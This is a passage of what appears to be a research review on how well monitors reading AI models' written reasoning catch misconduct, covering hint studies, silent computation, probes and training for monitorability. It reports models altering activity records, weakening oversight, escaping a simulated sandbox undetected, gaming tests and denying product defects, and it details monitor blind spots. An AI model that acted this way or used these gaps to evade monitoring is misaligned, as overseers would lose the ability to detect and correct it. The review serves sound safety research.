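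When hints are correct, the rise in accuracy shows more directly how much the models used them. On AIME, giving the answer as a number raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 18% to 48% and Gemini's from 68% to 94%. GPT-4o mentioned the hint in 4% of responses and Gemini in none. When the hint was a two-operator expression for the same answer, GPT-4o's accuracy rose only to 26% and Gemini's to 75%, but GPT-4o mentioned the hint in 14% of responses and Gemini in 78%. So the models used the harder hint less and mentioned it more, as Dhoot and Hao's results would suggest.

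But hints that need computation can still mislead a model. On GSM-Hard, GPT-4o got 73% right when the hint was a wrong number, 52% when it was a wrong two-operator expression and 40% when it was a wrong four-operator one. The two expressions lowered its accuracy by 16 and 28 points compared with no hint. It mentioned them in 21% and 39% of responses, which is more than the drops in accuracy, so it may have mentioned the hint every time it was misled. To confirm this, Marioriyad and colleagues would have to count mentions separately for the responses that gave the hinted answer.

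## Where monitoring of written reasoning can be relied on

A monitor that reads written reasoning can catch only what the text contains. The experiments suggest that how much it contains depends on whether the decision is a long computation, an easy act, a choice based on perception or a judgment that could go either way.

### Long computations

Monitoring is most reliable when a task takes more consecutive steps than the model can do silently. Korbak and colleagues argue that the model must then use its written reasoning as working memory, which lets a monitor read the intermediate results. For example, a model might calculate a drug dose from a patient's weight, kidney function and the strength of a solution. If it can't do this without writing, the monitor can check each number. An error in the text will probably carry through to the dose, as altered numbers usually carried through to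 the answer in Jia and Mu's multistep arithmetic.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the influence of individual reasoning steps without editing them. They had small Qwen3 models solve 180 maths problems ten times each. After every step, they made the model finish the problem 50 times from that point and counted how often it reached its original final answer. They call a step consequential if it changes the probability of reaching that answer by more than 10 percentage points, with at least 95% confidence. Nearly every response to problems from the AIME competition contained at least one consequential step, while fewer responses did on the easier GSM8K and MATH-500. A monitor is therefore more likely to have a consequential step to find when the problem is hard.

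Monitoring written reasoning still misses whatever the model does within a single forward pass. In a dose calculation, for example, the text may show the arithmetic but not why the model chose one dosing formula over another. Similarly, in Bürger and colleagues' medical task, the patient's sex influenced diagnoses without the written reasoning showing it.

### Easy acts

An AI agent clearing space on a server can delete the only backup without needing to reason about it first. The agent might write that it will remove old files, give a plausible reason, or not mention the backup. Innocent-looking text is therefore weak evidence that an action is harmless when the action requires little reasoning.

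A monitor may still catch many such acts, because models often write about things they could do without mentioning them. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own activity records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, and that their reasoning remained transparent in these cases. However, developers are more likely to discover misconduct that a model describes openly, so written reasoning probably reveals misconduct less often than known incidents suggest.

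When an act is easy, the action is often better evidence than the reasoning. A monitor can detect a command that deletes a backup whatever the model wrote beforehand. But action monitors also seem to do worst when the act is simple. The UK's AISI tested whether models could escape a simulated isolated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the least protected environment without an alert in 45% of its attempts (excluding runs in which it refused), compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

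### Choices based on perception

If a model misreads a scene, its reasoning can be coherent and sound sincere but still be wrong. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 pieces of reasoning from the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 against the camera images. They counted a piece as reliable if the scene supported its claims, the manoeuvre was safe and the stated reason justified the manoeuvre.

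Fifty of the 150 failed. Of these, 43 made a claim that the images didn't support, such as placing a vehicle directly ahead when it was in the next lane. Only 6 were logically incoherent. A monitor that reads the text without seeing the images could catch the incoherent ones but would probably miss most of the others.

The reasoning was also least reliable for manoeuvres that depend on judging other vehicles and lanes. It was reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping and 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 8 cases of yielding. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so these aren't the rates for ordinary driving. One person labelled most of the scenes.

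Giving the monitor the images would help it find misreadings, unless it misreads the same foggy scene in the same way. Knowing how the car's software is built would also help, because in some driving models the text can't affect the path, so checking the text may reveal nothing about where the car will go.

### Judgments near even odds

When a model is close to undecided, something minor can change its answer. The monitor sees an argument for the chosen option, with no sign that the model nearly chose the other one. Jeripity Venkata's pairs of similar arguments with opposite answers show how little most of the text may reveal.

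Du and colleagues tested this with 100 stories in which someone describes a personal conflict and asks whether they were in the wrong. They chose stories where most readers had said the person was in the wrong, then added a cue suggesting the opposite. The share of stories where Qwen3-1.7B answered that the person was not in the wrong rose from 37% without the cue to 95% with it. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%.

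So the cue usually settled the judgment before the model wrote anything, and the written reasoning had little effect. Someone reading a single response couldn't tell this, even if the response mentioned the cue. Running the same case several times, with and without the suspected cue, would reveal much more. There is time to do that for a decision about a loan or a benefit claim, but not when a self-driving car is approaching a junction.

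### Are dangerous tasks hard?

A common argument for monitoring is that the worst misconduct is difficult. To sabotage a research project over several weeks, a model would have to plan, keep track of what it had done and predict what people would notice. If it can't do all this silently, some of the plan must appear in its written reasoning, where a monitor might recognise it. AISI's assessment partly supports this argument. According to 凤凰网, AISI considers monitoring still useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

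But a hard task can include a harmful step that is easy. Suppose an agent repairing a company's payment system needs pages of written reasoning to find the fault. It also removes a permission check to make a test pass, which takes one line of code and no planning. The written reasoning can be necessary for the repair and still contain nothing about the decision that causes the harm.

The argument therefore has to apply to the harmful decision rather than the whole task. It also has to be specific to a model, because work that would take a person an afternoon of planning may take a model only a few written steps, or none.

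The mix of easy and hard cases can matter more than the quality of the monitor. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a monitor catches 90% of misconduct that needs writing and 30% of the rest. If e is the share of cases that need no writing, then

share caught = 0.9 × (1 − e) + 0.3 × e

| Easy cases | Caught among hard cases | Caught among easy cases | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
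| One fifth | 72% of all cases | 6% of all cases | 78% |
| Four fifths | 18% of all cases | 24% of all cases | 42% |

A developer who tested this monitor only on elaborate sabotage would measure 90% and might expect the same result in deployment. Nobody knows the real share of easy cases. The calculation also counts every case equally, so if the hard cases cause most of the damage, 42% understates the monitor's value.

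### Reviewing the reasoning before the action

Jia and Mu object that monitors are uninformative on easy tasks, where the written reasoning has little effect on the answer. On hard tasks, they argue, monitors detect errors too late, after the model has already followed them.

The objection about easy tasks is largely right, except for what models disclose without needing to. The objection about hard tasks leaves out the gap between reaching a decision and carrying it out. An agent usually writes its reasoning and then requests an action, such as running a command or sending a payment. Separate software carries out the request, and it can wait until a monitor has read the finished reasoning. Taylor and colleagues describe monitors that work this way, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that monitoring can trigger a review by a person. An error that has already spread through several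 steps by then may even be easier for the monitor to spot.

This reply fails when there is no time to wait. Alpamayo 1.5 writes new reasoning and a new 6.4-second path at every planning step. Either the monitor must be very fast, or the car needs a safe default action while it waits, and braking is a poor default on a busy motorway.

Sometimes the harmful act is the text itself, such as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and the user reads it as it appears. The developer could hold back the whole reply until a monitor has checked it, but the user would have to wait longer.

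Harm can also build up over many actions that each look innocent. An agent might copy customer records one at a time for legitimate-looking reasons, and hundreds may be copied before a monitor detects the pattern. A company that runs thousands of agents may also decide that holding every action for review is too slow or expensive, and read the reasoning only afterwards. It can then investigate what went wrong, but too late to prevent it. Holding only the actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, would be a reasonable compromise.

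### How much models can do without writing

Which tasks require written reasoning is changing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that lower perplexity in the base model (the model before its later training) and some changes to the architecture improve a model's ability to reason without written text.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

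perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. One plausible reason for the link is that human writing skips steps. To predict the next line of a proof or a program, a model often has to work out the missing steps without writing them down.

Developers have always tried to lower perplexity because doing so makes models more capable in general, so the loss of monitorability is a side effect of ordinary progress. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what their reasoning contains. It calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent.

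AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar trend in pre-release tests of models. Taylor and colleagues write that some of the relevant properties are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. The clearest example is the maths result mentioned at the start, in which GPT-6 Astra raised the limit from about six minutes of a strong student's work to about 40 minutes.

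The rise from six minutes to 40 is nearly three doublings. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that the length of the tasks that models can do without written reasoning doubled roughly once a year. At that rate, the same rise would take more than two and a half years. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but Astra looks well ahead of the earlier trend.

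draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects evidence that perplexity and silent ability are strongly correlated. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, it estimates that OpenAI's internal model can silently do a task that takes a person 25 minutes. The error range is 15 to 50 minutes. If the trend holds, models would manage hour-long tasks by 2027. AISI's 40 minutes falls within the range, though it concerns a different model and only maths.

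Architecture can also increase how much a model does without writing. draganover notes that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs its internal states through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Running the layers four times should allow roughly four times as many consecutive operations without writing. Barlark reports that Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models on one benchmark of what models can do without written reasoning. A developer could therefore build a model that does far more without writing, even at the same perplexity.

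Past trends may also be a poor guide to the speed of the change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses figures that OpenAI released in November. Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large improvement by GPT-6.2. OpenAI acknowledges that it measured this on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

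More direct tests of monitorability also suggest that it is declining. The post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which says that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledges a decline for Gemini 4 Argon. In the earlier illustration, if the share of misconduct that needs no written reasoning rose from a fifth to a half, the same monitor would catch 60% of all misconduct instead of 78%.

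### Testing each task without written reasoning

Developers can track this by measuring a model's no-reasoning accuracy separately for each task it will do. For the agent that repairs payment systems, they could test whether it can find a fault, edit a permission check or change a payee without writing any reasoning first. If it can edit the check this way but can't find the fault, they know to watch the edits directly. They would have to repeat the tests for every new model, because models differ widely in what they can do without written reasoning, as Dhoot and Hao found with hints.

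A monitor can count on seeing a model's reasoning only if the model's accuracy without written reasoning is very low. At 5% accuracy, a model would still succeed without written reasoning about 50 times in 1,000 attempts. A strict limit, such as Bürger and colleagues' 1%, is safer. A careful test should also allow filler text, since it helps some models.

Outsiders can't always run such tests because, as Barlark reports, customers can't always turn off a model's reasoning. The analysis left out any Claude model that reasoned in more than 10% of samples. For the Claude models it kept, it marked any sample with reasoning as wrong. Some of those answers might have been right without the reasoning, so this method can underestimate how well a model does without it. Developers fully control their own models and could publish better figures.

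### Reading internal states

Activation probes may help most with easy tasks, because the model's internal states can contain the answer before the text does, as Boppana and colleagues found on MMLU. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with monitors on three sets of harmful requests. Both methods had to predict, from part of the reasoning, whether a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model would go on to give an unsafe response.

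The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, so guessing gets 50%. On every set, the probes scored higher (68.5–74.1%) than the two monitors (60.5–68.1%). But the probes were trained on labelled examples, whereas the monitors were general-purpose models, one of them quite small. Some of the gap may come from the probes' training rather than from extra information in the internal states.

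A probe may also detect only what is already written in the text. The post *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough* raises this concern about probes that predicted agents' tool use and some kinds of risk with promising accuracy. A researcher could check this by comparing the probe with a monitor trained on the same examples, or by testing the probe on cases where the text doesn't mention the risk. Without such a test, a probe that works well on hard tasks might still miss the unmentioned acts it was supposed to detect.

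### Comparing the reasoning with the action

A monitor can also check whether a model does what it wrote it would do. This check is useful even if the text didn't cause the action, because a mismatch is still a warning. If an agent writes that it will only read a file and then requests a command that changes the file, the software can stop the command.

Yu and colleagues tried this on the 100 cases in which Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning was reliable. By their own labels, the path didn't match the text in 26 cases. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. Mismatches therefore accounted for most of the unsafe paths, though there were only nine in total. In a separate set from hazardous scenes, 10 of 15 unsafe paths were mismatches, so the check could not have found the other five.

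Automating the comparison is hard because the text describes manoeuvres while the path is a list of coordinates, in which following a bend can look like a lane change. Giving AI judges the car's position relative to the lanes raised their F1 score from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82. F1 combines the share of real mismatches that a judge finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. False alarms were still common.

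Before this test, people had also removed the unreliable reasoning by hand, but a monitor in a moving car would have to deal with it. If the car misjudges a gap and then changes lanes exactly as it wrote, the text and the path match despite the error.

### Finding the steps that mattered

Long reasoning takes a lot of work to check, so it would help if a second model could pick out the steps that determined the answer. Du and colleagues found that models are poor at this. One geometry solution contains two sentences that look equally important to a reader. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, that chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

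In the responses used to test the judges, fewer than one step in forty was consequential. The best judge without special training did better than chance, but scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise. Training judges on measured examples helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, bringing them to roughly half of that maximum, but they reached only 10–20% of it when the answer was right.

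The tests covered maths by small models, and a step can be necessary without being consequential in this sense. Writing a step doesn't change the odds of a given answer if the model would almost certainly have written an equivalent one anyway. A monitor looking for misconduct can notice a stated plan to delete records without identifying which sentence mattered. But how important a sentence sounds isn't a good reason to dismiss such a plan as idle or to trust a reassuring statement.

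### Training for more informative reasoning

Developers could also train models to write reasoning that reveals more about what they will do. Anwar and colleagues reward text that makes the model's own output easier to predict than the question alone does. They have the model write several pieces of reasoning for the same question, each followed by an output, and score each piece by

reward = [ln(probability of the output after its own reasoning) − ln(average probability of that output after all the pieces)] ÷ length of the output

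Suppose there are four pieces of reasoning, and a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the others. The average probability is 0.35, so the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. The training concentrates on the least informative pieces and penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given text. It doesn't use a monitor or labels for good or bad behaviour.

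They first applied it to two models that earlier training had left with uninformative reasoning. One wrote code that passed visible tests but failed hidden ones. The other answered customer support queries and denied that products had defects.

| Model | Misconduct before | Misconduct after | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer support | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

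Multiplying the columns gives the share of responses with misconduct that the monitor missed. That share fell from about 85% to 17% for the coding model, and from about 34% to 2% for the support model's responses about defective products. Most of the coding model's improvement came from cheating less often, since the share would have fallen to 26% even if the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of the cheating. False alarms for the coding model rose slightly, from 2.9% to 3.9%.

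The training also partly restored the monitorability of reasoning that the researchers had shortened to save money. On GPQA-Diamond, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, as rated by an AI judge, and kept 80% of the savings. On AIME, it recovered only 24%.

In models with undamaged reasoning, the gains were smaller. On the three sets of harmful requests, the balanced accuracy of the monitors rose by 3 to 11 percentage points and that of the probes by 3 to 9. There is less evidence that the answers came to depend more on the text. On GPQA-Diamond, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's responses with a consequential passage rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5%, well within the margin of error, while the reasoning became over 60% longer. More predictive text can help a monitor even if the text has no more effect on the answer than before. The experiments have not yet tested whether these gains extend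 to misconduct that arises naturally in stronger agents.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three other training methods, including one that rewards the model directly based on a monitor's results. Monitorability generally improved, but how much depended on the method, the model and the monitor. The study's two scores sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task.

Anwar and colleagues' reward has a weakness on easy acts. If a model gives the same output whatever reasoning it writes, the reasoning doesn't change the output's probability, so the reward is ln 1, which is zero. An agent that always deleted the backup would get no more reward for mentioning the deletion in its reasoning than for leaving it out.
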